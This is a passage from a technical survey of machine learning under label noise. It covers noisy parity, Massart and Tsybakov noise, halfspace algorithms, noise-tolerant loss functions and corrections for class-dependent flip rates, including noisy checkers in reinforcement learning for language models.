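This takes about 160 billion examples, which is still far less work than trying 10³⁰ candidates. With so few attributes and so little noise, another method takes even less work. The learner can draw 100 independent examples, solve them as if every label were correct, and test the solution on further data. All 100 labels are correct about once in 38,000 attempts. But for a fixed flip rate, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of attributes n. With about ½·log₂ n blocks, the algorithm of Blum and colleagues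 needs only 2^O(n/log n) steps and examples, where the exponent grows no faster than a constant times n/log n. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this running time "still far from polynomial".

The improvement settled a question about Kearns's model by showing that an algorithm can tolerate noise without being expressible as statistical queries. If only the first log n · log log n attributes can matter, up to a constant factor, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, but statistical queries cannot learn this smaller class efficiently. Blum and colleagues also found that allowing queries about groups of up to about log n examples does not expand what statistical query algorithms can learn, at least when the goal is only to do noticeably better than guessing.

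No polynomial-time algorithm for parity with noise was known in late 2026. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) lists the problem as unresolved, and so does Diochnos.

### Flip rates that vary from item to item

The correction for statistical queries relies on one flip rate for all items. Suppose instead that the rate can vary between items, from 0 to 20%. Suppose also that 30% of applicants fail condition A, and that 4% of all applicants fail A but carry the label "eligible". A could be part of the rule, with about 13% of the labels in the group that fails it wrong, or A could be irrelevant and the labels accurate. The learner can't tell which correction to apply.

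Massart noise lets the flip rate ρ(x) vary between items, up to some maximum ρ_max below 1/2. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) notes that this model is equivalent to the adversary Sloan studied. By Sloan's theorem, learning under Massart noise therefore needs no more examples than learning under random flips at rate ρ_max, provided that a perfect rule is among the candidates.

The bound still excludes items that are close to a coin toss, such as a blurry image or an ambiguous sentence. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, study a weaker condition that permits such items if they are rare. In terms of the noisy posterior η̃(x), the two conditions are:

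- **Massart:** |η̃(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every item, where γ = 1/2 − ρ_max when each item has one definite true label.
- **Tsybakov:** the probability that |η̃(x) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C·t^(α/(1 − α)) for every t > 0, where C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1.

Both also require the target to be in the class of candidates. In Tsybakov's condition, a larger α means fewer items with a label probability near 1/2. As α approaches 1, these items disappear and the condition approaches Massart's. As α approaches 0, it stops excluding anything.

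In an example with α = 0.5, photographs are spread evenly along a scale from −1, a typical husky, to 1, a typical wolf. The true class changes at 0, and the flip rate rises linearly from zero at either end to 1/2 in the middle. Then |η̃(x) − 1/2| equals |x|/2, which is at most t with probability 2t. The exponent α/(1 − α) is therefore 1, so α = 0.5.

If the class has VC dimension d and the learner has n labels, the best achievable excess error is, apart from constants and a term for the confidence level,

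(d/n)^(1/(2 − α)).

This is how much the classifier's error exceeds the target's on labels as noisy as the training labels, so it still has to be converted into excess risk on true labels. A mistake on item x increases the expected error on noisy labels by only 1 − 2ρ(x), which is close to zero when ρ(x) is near 1/2. In the photograph example, moving the cutoff from 0 to 0.2 mislabels 10% of the photographs but raises the error on noisy labels by only 1 percentage point. In general, the share of items on which a classifier differs from the target is at most a constant times the α-th power of its excess error on noisy labels. The next table omits the constants and sets d/n to 0.001, or 1,000 labels per unit of VC dimension.

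| α | Excess error on noisy labels | Bound on disagreement with the target | Labels per unit of d for 1% excess noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | none | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 |

When each item has a definite true label, the learned rule is wrong exactly when it disagrees with the target. Label errors concentrated near the boundary then do more harm than you would expect from the usual rate, because the learned rule and the target are likely to differ there.

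Before 2026, theorists had proved only that no method could beat this rate and that empirical risk minimization came within a logarithmic factor of it. Massart and Nédélec's 2006 upper bound has (d/n)·log(n/d) in place of d/n, which makes it about 4.6 times as large when α = 0.5 and d/n = 0.001. In August 2026, Hanneke and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor for every α strictly between 0 and 1, for large enough samples. Their algorithm divides the items into regions with similar noise levels and picks a classifier whose error stays within a separate limit in each region.

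The classifier it picks always belongs to the original class, which Hanneke and colleagues found surprising. When every label is correct, a learner restricted to the original class cannot always reach the optimal rate, and the known optimal methods combine several classifiers by majority vote.

### An efficient algorithm for halfspaces

These rates measure how many labels a learner needs. The question of whether the learning could be done efficiently under Massart noise stayed open much longer. A halfspace is a rule that gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and answers 1 if the total exceeds a cutoff. A credit score with a pass mark is an example. Conjunctions ("A and C and F") and disjunctions ("A or C or F") are special cases. In 1988 Sloan asked whether any efficient algorithm could learn disjunctions under what is now called Massart noise. According to *Near-Optimal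 Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), more than thirty years later researchers did not even know whether an efficient algorithm could reach 49% error on halfspaces when at most 1% of labels were flipped.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave an efficient algorithm that works for every distribution of items. It is easiest to follow through the penalty that it minimizes. For a candidate halfspace, let s(x) be the weighted total minus the cutoff, and let λ be a number slightly above ρ_max and at most 1/2. Every disagreement with a label adds (1 − λ)·|s(x)| to the candidate's penalty, and every agreement subtracts λ·|s(x)|. If the candidate disagrees with the noisy label of x with probability e(x), the expected contribution of that item is

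|s(x)|·(e(x) − λ).

The true halfspace has a negative average penalty, because its e(x) equals ρ(x), which is below λ for every item. The penalty is a convex function of the weights, so a computer can efficiently find the candidate with the lowest average penalty among weights of bounded size. This candidate may differ from the true halfspace, but its average penalty must also be negative.

A negative weighted average means that, for some threshold T, the candidate disagrees with less than a fraction λ of the labels on items with |s(x)| > T. The learner keeps the candidate's answers beyond T and runs the same procedure on the remaining items. The true halfspace still fits those items with a flip rate below λ, so the argument applies again. The rest of the proof shows that each round settles enough items for the process to finish in polynomial time. The learner outputs a list of halfspaces,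 each with a region in which to use it.

### The gap between the worst and the average flip rate

The final classifier has an error of at most ρ_max + ε, which Diochnos points out is measured on noisy labels. Under uniform noise, this guarantee is strong. If 40% of labels are flipped and ε = 1%, for example, the true error is at most 5%.

*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that when flip rates vary, the lowest achievable error on noisy labels is the average flip rate, which can be far below the highest. Suppose that 1% of items have a flip rate of 40% and the rest always have correct labels. The target disagrees with 0.4% of the labels, but the guarantee allows the learner to disagree with just over 40% of them, nearly all on items whose labels are never wrong. This can happen because the algorithm stops improving a region once the disagreement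 rate there is below λ, and it cannot detect when a region with 30% disagreement should have none.

Later work suggests that the weakness comes from the problem itself. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* proved that no efficient query algorithm can always bring the error below a constant fraction of ρ_max, even when the average flip rate is far smaller. Other kinds of algorithm might still have done better, since on parity an algorithm can succeed where queries fail. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) extended the conclusion to all efficient algorithms, assuming that a problem called learning with errors is hard. This problem is a relative of noisy parity in which the equations use arithmetic modulo a larger number and most errors are small.

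Researchers still rely on that assumption. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026) uses it to argue that other simple classes are hard to learn. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for some versions of the underlying problem with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems without such structure. The lack of a better attack on those systems is evidence for the assumption but doesn't prove it.

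Progress on the general problem has therefore come mostly from using fewer labels to reach the same error of ρ_max + ε. Two papers from January 2025 assume a margin γ, so that, after scaling, no item lies within γ of the true boundary. The previous best efficient method required about 1/(γ⁴ε³) labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* both reduced this to about 1/(γ²ε²). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the number of labels given by these formulas falls from 80 million to 40,000. The second paper's algorithm also returns a single halfspace instead of a list.

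Efficient algorithms need assumptions about the items to get close to the average flip rate. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes a line of polynomial-time algorithms for items spread evenly over a sphere and extends it to a broader family of distributions. Such a guarantee is of little use if the real items are distributed differently, and a user may have no easy way to check. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) therefore combines the learner with a test. If the items follow a Gaussian distribution and the noise satisfies Massart's bound, the test accepts with high probability. Whenever it accepts, the error is very likely to be close to the best achievable, even if the assumptions are false. However, this method needs a sample that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of attributes as the allowed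 error shrinks.

With strong enough assumptions about the items, an efficient learner can do without a bound on the flip rates. Neeman (2026), in *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces*, allows arbitrary wrong labels but assumes that all combinations of n yes-or-no attributes are equally likely and that the learner may choose items and ask for their labels. The algorithm finds a halfspace whose error on the given labels, though not necessarily on the true ones, is within ε of the best-fitting halfspace's. It runs in time poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε), whereas the best earlier running time was n^poly(1/ε), in which a smaller ε raises the power of n. Diochnos notes that when both the distribution and the labels may be arbitrary, learning conjunctions is NP-hard even if the learner may answer with any halfspace.

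## From 2008: loss functions that tolerate random flips

The algorithms in the theory of the 1980s and 1990s count errors or query statistics. In practice, people usually train a classifier by minimizing a smooth loss. The classifier gives each item a score s(x) and answers 1 if the score is positive. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, the product z = y·s(x), called the margin, is positive when the classifier agrees with the label and large when it agrees confidently. Counting errors assigns a loss of 1 to a negative margin and 0 to a positive one. This loss is flat on both sides of zero, so a small change in the classifier's weights usually leaves the count unchanged, and the count can't be used to decide which way to adjust them.

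A smooth loss φ(z) replaces the step with a curve that falls as the margin grows. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the exponential loss is e^(−z). Both are convex, so when the score is linear in its weights, every local minimum of the average loss is a global minimum. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) notes that the drawback of convex losses is a sometimes large gap between the curve and the step. At a margin of −5, the step is 1, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148.

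For a long time this gap seemed to affect only the steepest losses. AdaBoost, a popular method that builds a weighted vote of simple rules by reducing the exponential loss, often did badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that the exponential loss puts too much weight on mislabeled examples, so researchers proposed versions with gentler curves, such as LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. Theorists had also proved that several boosting methods are consistent if their votes can approximate any scoring function.

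### Four examples that defeat every convex potential

In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2009, first announced in 2008), Long and Servedio proved that a gentler loss curve is not enough to tolerate random flips. Their theorem covers every "convex potential", meaning a loss that is convex and smooth, never increases, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. For any such loss and any uniform flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there are four examples that a linear rule can classify perfectly, but the linear rule with the lowest average noisy loss gets two of them wrong.

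Each example has two attributes, and all four true labels are positive. One example, at (1, 0), has a large margin. A "puller" is at (γ, 5γ), and two identical "penalizers" are at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the flip rate. A rule that uses only the first attribute classifies all four correctly.

With logistic loss, 10% of labels flipped and γ = 0.01, the average noisy loss is lowest when the weights are about 2.3 on the first attribute and 18.8 on the second.

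| Example | Position | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 2.32 | right |
| Puller | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 | right |
| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.16 | wrong |

With 10% flips, the expected logistic loss on a single example is lowest at a score of ln 9, or about 2.2. The first attribute alone would need a weight of 220 to give the penalizers this score. Each flipped copy of the large-margin example would then have a loss of about 220, so the weight stays near 2.3 and the other three examples get scores close to zero. Increasing the second weight raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, which reduces the total loss even after the penalizers are misclassified. Minimizing the number of errors would have led to the right rule, because the rule that uses only the first attribute disagrees with 10% of the noisy labels, while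 the one in the table disagrees with half of them.

Long and Servedio also showed that two common safeguards fail. Stopping the training early does not help, because they can rotate the four examples so that boosting reaches the bad rule in its first step. Limiting the total size of the weights does not help either if the limit is fixed before the data are chosen. In a test with 21 yes-or-no attributes and 10% label flips, an equal vote of all the attributes would have classified every clean example correctly. The average training error was nevertheless 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for negative margins.

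The theorem is a worst-case result, with examples tailored to the loss and the flip rate. It also requires a linear score, and Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that this linearity is the real cause of the failure. Their boosting algorithm follows the same general scheme and still minimizes a convex loss. It can fail on Long and Servedio's data with linear rules, but with decision trees it learns the target at any flip rate below 1/2. A tree can put the three distinct positions in separate branches and give each a score of 2.2, so fitting one position doesn't worsen the fit at another.

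*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) explains why a model that can represent any scoring function reaches the target with any convex potential. Uniform flips leave the noisy posterior on the same side of 1/2 as the clean one. However, such a rich model needs more data. If the model has to stay simple, one can change the loss instead.

### The symmetry condition

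Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a learning method noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels gives the same accuracy on true labels as training on clean ones. They found that counting errors has strong tolerance properties, that squared error tolerates only uniform noise, and that the other losses they studied are not tolerant. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a simple sufficient condition for any number of classes K. Let L(f(x), k) be the loss of classifier f on item x when the label is k. The loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is a constant C, whatever the classifier predicts:

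L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C.

Under uniform noise, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ρ and becomes each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability ρ/(K − 1). If R is the expected loss on true labels, symmetry makes the expected total over the wrong labels C − R. The expected loss on noisy labels is therefore

(1 − ρ)·R + (ρ/(K − 1))·(C − R) = (1 − ρK/(K − 1))·R + ρC/(K − 1).

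The last term is the same for every classifier. If ρ is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of R is positive, so the classifier with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. This extends the ranking argument that Angluin and Laird used for error counts to any symmetric loss, including smooth ones.

With ten classes and a flip rate of 60%, the factor is 1 − 0.6 × 10/9 = 1/3. The true label then appears only 40% of the time, but each wrong label appears 6.7% of the time. The tolerance holds for flip rates below 90%, the rate at which all ten labels become equally likely.

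Mean absolute error satisfies the condition. A neural network typically turns its scores into probabilities p₁ to p_K that add up to 1. Mean absolute error adds up the distances between these probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the labeled class y and 0 for the others. The labeled class contributes 1 − p_y and the others together contribute the same amount, so the loss is 2(1 − p_y), or 1 − p_y if we drop the factor 2. Summing 1 − p_k over all K classes gives K − 1 for any prediction, so C = 9 for ten classes. In the example with 60% flips, a clean loss of R becomes a noisy loss of R/3 + 0.6. Classifiers with clean losses of 0.1 and 0.4 have noisy losses of about 0.63 and 0.73, so their order is preserved.

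Cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural networks, is −ln p_y and fails the condition. Its sum over ten labels is 23.0 if each class has probability 0.1, but 41.5 if one class has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Uniform noise adds a fixed fraction of this sum to the average loss, which penalizes confident predictions. An unrestricted model becomes less confident everywhere without changing its answers, but a restricted model may have to change some of them, as happened with the penalizers.

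Ghosh and colleagues need stronger assumptions when the noise is not uniform. If the flip rate varies between items but all wrong labels remain equally likely, their proof of tolerance requires that some classifier achieve zero loss on the true labels. If the lowest achievable clean loss is instead 0.05, with ten classes and no flip rate above 60%, they can guarantee only a clean loss of at most 0.05/(1/3) = 0.15. For class-conditional noise, they again assume that zero clean loss is achievable, and also that items in each class keep their true label more often than they receive any particular wrong one. They concede that the zero-loss condition is restrictive, but symmetric losses did well in their experiments even where it might not hold.

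### The unhinged loss

Mean absolute error is not convex in the network's scores. For two classes, van Rooyen and colleagues asked whether a loss could be both convex and symmetric. Symmetry requires φ(z) + φ(−z) = C, so φ(z) = C − φ(−z). If φ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, and only a straight line is both. Up to scaling and shifting, the one useful candidate is

φ(z) = 1 − z.

Van Rooyen and colleagues named their loss, 1 − z, "unhinged" because it is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), without the cutoff at zero. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it keeps falling below zero as the margin z grows, while a convex potential must level off at zero. For a positive example with score s and a flip rate of 10%, the expected unhinged loss is 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1(1 + s) = 1 − 0.8s. Raising s always lowers the loss on the correctly labeled copies by more than it raises the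 loss on the flipped ones, so the noise only makes the slope shallower.

The loss has no lowest value, so the learner must limit the size of the weights. The best linear rule then points toward the average of the examples, after multiplying each negative example's attributes by −1. On Long and Servedio's data with γ = 0.01, this average is (0.2575, 0.0075), which gives all four examples a positive score. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks the average by a fifth but doesn't change its direction.

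However, noise tolerance guarantees only that noise does no further harm. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, found clean data on which the unhinged loss fails. Again all labels are positive. A quarter of the data sit at (1, 0), a quarter near (γ, 1) and half at (γ, −2γ). With γ = 0.05, the average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a slightly negative score. The rule gets that half of the data wrong, although the first attribute alone would classify everything correctly. Increasing the margin of a correctly classified example lowers the loss as much as increasing the margin of a misclassified one, so a few easy examples can outweigh many hard ones.

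Squared error has the same weakness. Uniform flips only rescale the linear rule that minimizes it, but on Long and Servedio's four examples with γ = 0.01, that rule misclassifies the penalizers, with a score of about −0.10, even when every label is correct.

These failures also qualify a practical suggestion by van Rooyen and colleagues, who proved that a strong penalty on large weights makes any twice-differentiable convex potential behave like the unhinged loss, and so makes most standard learners tolerant of uniform noise. The penalty keeps all scores near zero, where the curve is almost a straight line. Long and Servedio's earlier example with limited weights relies on this, because a learner with a nearly straight loss gains as much from examples it already gets right as from its mistakes. Long and Servedio nonetheless noted in 2021 that the unhinged loss achieves reasonable accuracy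 on natural data, where it resembles a standard method that models each class as a round cloud of points.

### Why tolerant losses learn slowly

The theorems about symmetric losses concern the classifier with the lowest expected loss, which training may not find. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) tested several losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. With 40% uniform flips on CIFAR-10, training with mean absolute error reached 84.3% accuracy, against 69.7% with cross-entropy. But on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, mean absolute error reached only 16.7%, against 77.3% with cross-entropy.

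The difference comes from how strongly each example affects training. Under cross-entropy, a gradient descent step pushes up the score of an example's labeled class in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives that label. Under mean absolute error, the push is proportional to p_y(1 − p_y), which is close to zero when p_y is small. Wrong labels often have a small p_y, so they have little effect on training. But an untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of around 0.01, so the correct labels have almost no effect either.

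Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018). Their loss is

L_q = (1 − p_y^q) / q,

where q lies between 0 and 1. At q = 1 it equals mean absolute error, and as q approaches 0 it approaches cross-entropy. The force is p_y^q·(1 − p_y).

| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.5 | Mean absolute error |
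|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.09 |

With an intermediate q, generalized cross-entropy gives labels that the model considers improbable more influence on training than mean absolute error does, but it is not exactly symmetric. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it was less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy on clean labels (61.4% against 77.3%) but more accurate with 60% uniform flips (46.3% against 29.0%).

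Normalization restores exact symmetry by dividing the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all K labels, so the normalized losses always add up to 1. But the normalized loss can fall just because the denominator grows. Suppose a network with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. Its normalized cross-entropy is 0.20. If the other probabilities change to 0.499 and 0.001, the loss falls to 0.08, although the probability of the correct class is still 0.5.

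*Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2020. It sums an "active" loss, which acts only on the labeled class, and a "passive" loss, which explicitly pushes down the probabilities of the other classes. Normalized cross-entropy is active and mean absolute error is passive. Both are symmetric, so their sum is symmetric, and it trains much better than either alone.

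### Asymmetric losses

A learner doesn't need a symmetric loss if the correct label is the most common one for every item. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed asymmetric losses. Suppose t is the label an item is most likely to receive. A loss is asymmetric for that item's label probabilities if its average over the noisy labels is smallest when the prediction gives class t a probability of 1. Cross-entropy is not asymmetric, because its best prediction equals the noisy probabilities, but mean absolute error is asymmetric whenever there is a single most common label.

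Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, give an easy check for other losses that depend only on p_y. They define the variation ratio as the steepest slope of the loss divided by its shallowest slope, as p_y runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 for mean absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy. Moving a little probability from class i to class t lowers class t's term in the average loss by at least w_t times the shallowest slope per unit moved, and raises class i's term by at most w_i times the steepest. The move therefore never raises the average loss if the variation ratio is at most w_t/w_i.

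With ten classes and 80% uniform flips, the correct label has a probability of 0.2 and each wrong one 0.089, so the loss's variation ratio can be at most 2.25. Wang and colleagues change cross-entropy to −ln(p_y + a), which has a variation ratio of (1 + a)/a and meets the limit if a is at least 0.8. If 40% of one class's labels instead flip to a single other class, the limit is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a must be at least 2. On CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform flips, their loss reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 19.0% for ordinary cross-entropy.

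Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, combine two components. The first reduces the loss on the given label while keeping the other classes apart from it, and the second compares the given label with each alternative in turn. They call one version the balanced quadratic function. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results as percentage accuracy. The joint asymmetric loss in the table, from Wang, Liu and colleagues, pairs normalized cross-entropy with a squared error whose target for the labeled class is above 1.

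| Loss | Clean | 40% uniform | 40% class-conditional | 60% instance-dependent | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 64.6 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 51.6 |
| Normalized cross-entropy | 29.5 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Normalized cross-entropy plus mean absolute error | 68.0 | 58.1 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 55.1 |
| Joint asymmetric loss | 70.7 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 59.3 |
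| Balanced quadratic function | 71.5 | 64.6 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 59.8 |

The newest losses no longer reduce accuracy on clean labels. They beat cross-entropy by about 25 percentage points under uniform flips but by only 10 on labels from human annotators, where the two best losses differ by half a point.

Differences between losses can also depend on the details of training. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a multi-class version of the unhinged loss on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-conditional noise. It reached 42.6% accuracy when the step size decreased gradually, and 64.8% when the step size stayed constant until a single cut near the end. The same change raised cross-entropy only from 45.5% to 49.1%. The unhinged loss's gain of 22.2 points is larger than most of the differences between losses in the table.

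The theorems behind the asymmetric losses assume that, for every item, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one, and that training finds the lowest expected loss. Hu and Ma also assume that each item has exactly one correct label. They point out that a loss can meet the theoretical conditions and still overfit. In their experiments with some supposedly robust losses, accuracy fell late in training as the network began to memorize wrong labels.

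The assumption of one correct label matters most when flip rates differ between classes. The photograph from the earlier example probably shows a wolf but gets the label "wolf" only 46% of the time. Mean absolute error and the asymmetric losses favor the most common noisy label, so with unlimited data they make a flexible network predict "husky" with full confidence. A learner who knows the flip rates can avoid this mistake by correcting the loss.

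## From 2013: error rates that differ between classes

In the wolf and husky example, with flip rates of 30% and 10%, the noisy posterior was η̃(x) = 0.6·η(x) + 0.1 and the correct cutoff was 0.4. For any two flip rates the cutoff is

(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋) / 2.

A learner who keeps the threshold at 1/2 answers "wolf" only when the true probability of a wolf exceeds 2/3, because 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.5. Every photograph with a true probability between 1/2 and 2/3 therefore gets the less likely answer. Suppose 12% of photographs fall in that range, spread evenly. "Husky" is wrong for 58.3% of them, and "wolf" would be wrong for 41.7%. The excess risk is therefore 2 percentage points, however many labels the learner has.

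The wrong cutoff of 1/2 does no harm if every photograph is unmistakable, since 70% and 10% lie on opposite sides of it. But if wolves lose their label 60% of the time, even an unmistakable wolf gets the label "wolf" only 40% of the time, so the majority label is wrong for the whole class. A learner who knows the rates can still classify every unmistakable photograph correctly by setting the cutoff at 25%. Recovery requires only that ρ₊ + ρ₋ be less than 1, because at exactly 1, wolves and huskies get the label "wolf" equally often. Zhu and colleagues point out that this condition requires the label to be informative about each item, which is different from agreeing with the truth on average.

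### A loss that averages out the flips

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct any loss function for known flip rates. For a given score, let ℓ₊ be the loss if the label is "wolf" and ℓ₋ the loss if it is "husky". The aim is to find replacements ℓ̃₊ and ℓ̃₋ whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. That gives one equation for true wolves and one for true huskies:

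(1 − ρ₊)·ℓ̃₊ + ρ₊·ℓ̃₋ = ℓ₊

ρ₋·ℓ̃₊ + (1 − ρ₋)·ℓ̃₋ = ℓ₋

Solving them gives

ℓ̃₊ = ((1 − ρ₋)·ℓ₊ − ρ₊·ℓ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃₋ = ((1 − ρ₊)·ℓ₋ − ρ₋·ℓ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

To check this on a single photograph, suppose the classifier answers "wolf" and the loss counts errors, so ℓ₊ = 0 and ℓ₋ = 1. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the corrected loss is −0.3/0.6 = −1/2 if the label is "wolf" and 0.7/0.6 = 7/6 if it is "husky".

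| | Label "wolf", loss −1/2 | Label "husky", loss 7/6 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True wolf** | 70% | 30% | −0.35 + 0.35 = 0 |
| **True husky** | 10% | 90% | −0.05 + 1.05 = 1 |

The averages are the losses the classifier would have had on true labels. This extends the correction for statistical queries to two flip rates and any loss. With more than two classes, the equations come from the transition matrix.

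For the logistic loss, the correction only adds a linear term in the score s, subtracting s/2 from the loss on a "wolf" label and adding s/6 to the loss on a "husky" label, so the corrected loss remains convex. Natarajan and colleagues proved that this holds for any convex loss whose curvature at a given score is the same for both labels, which includes squared error but not the hinge loss. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the corrected logistic loss because it falls below zero and keeps decreasing as the margin grows. Its expected value equals the clean loss, so making that value low enough gives the right rule on their four examples.

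Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, gave an even simpler view of the correction. For linear rules and losses such as the logistic loss, the labels affect the total loss only through the average of each item's attributes multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. A learner can therefore correct that average and otherwise train as usual. With the rates in the example, the learner counts each "wolf" label as 2 and each "husky" label as −4/3. A true wolf then counts on average as 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4/3 = 1, as it would with clean labels.

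The correction makes the loss more sensitive to chance. Its steepest slope can be

(1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

times that of the original, and the main term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound grows by the same factor. Because that term typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the factor. For flip rates of 30% and 10% the factor is 2, so the bound requires about four times as many labels as it does without noise. For 60% and 30% it requires 169 times as many, and for 50% and 49% about 10,000 times as many.

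### Automatic checkers with two error rates

Language models now learn from a similar kind of noisy label. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program such as a test suite marks a model's answers right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes such a program by two flip rates. If it rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.1. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average across several answers to the same question. The comparison cancels the constant 0.1, leaving a signal scaled by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ = 0.6. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) estimates the flip rates and corrects the rewards so that each training step is right on average. Researchers have also applied such corrections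 to human preference labels.

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), checker errors mostly slow training down as long as this factor is positive, but no amount of computing helps if the factor is zero or negative. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested the first half of that prediction by adding controlled errors to the rewards of two small models learning to solve school mathematics problems. The resulting gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computing power. A finite experiment cannot refute a claim about where training eventually ends, but this one suggests that extra computing is a poor substitute for a better checker. Real checkers also make errors that are not random. For example, a test suite that misses a bug will accept the same faulty program every time.

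### Reweighting the classes

Natarajan and colleagues' second method keeps the original loss but weights the two labels differently. Disagreeing with a "wolf" label adds a loss of 1 − α and disagreeing with a "husky" label adds α, where α is the correct cutoff, here 0.4. The doubtful photograph from the earlier example is labeled "wolf" 46% of the time. The average loss is 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276 for answering "husky" and 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.216 for answering "wolf", so the learner now picks "wolf", the right answer. The "wolf" label gets the larger weight because wolves are mislabeled more often than huskies.

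For every classifier, the weighted error on noisy labels equals the true error multiplied by (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2, plus a constant. The weighted error therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as the true error. This result also explained why weighted logistic regression and weighted support vector machines, which were already popular, could work despite this kind of noise.

Weighting keeps every convex loss convex, including the hinge loss, but its guarantee for smooth losses requires a rich enough class of scoring functions. If the flip rates are equal, the weights are equal, so the method reduces to ordinary training and still fails on Long and Servedio's four examples.

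Natarajan and colleagues tested both methods on six small data sets with flip rates of 30% and 10%. The second column below, calculated from the class sizes, gives the accuracy of always choosing the larger class. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | Larger class | Corrected logistic loss | Weighted support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 69.8 | 80.3 | 92.5 |
| Image | 57.0 | 82.6 | 89.3 |
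| Heart | 55.6 | 84.4 | 57.0 |
| Diabetes | 65.1 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| German credit | 70.0 | 71.4 | 68.4 |
| Breast cancer | 70.7 | 70.1 | 67.8 |

Neither method was better on all six sets. On four of them, the weighted method was within three points of a rule that ignores the item. The two methods differ in the type of classifier as well as the correction, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

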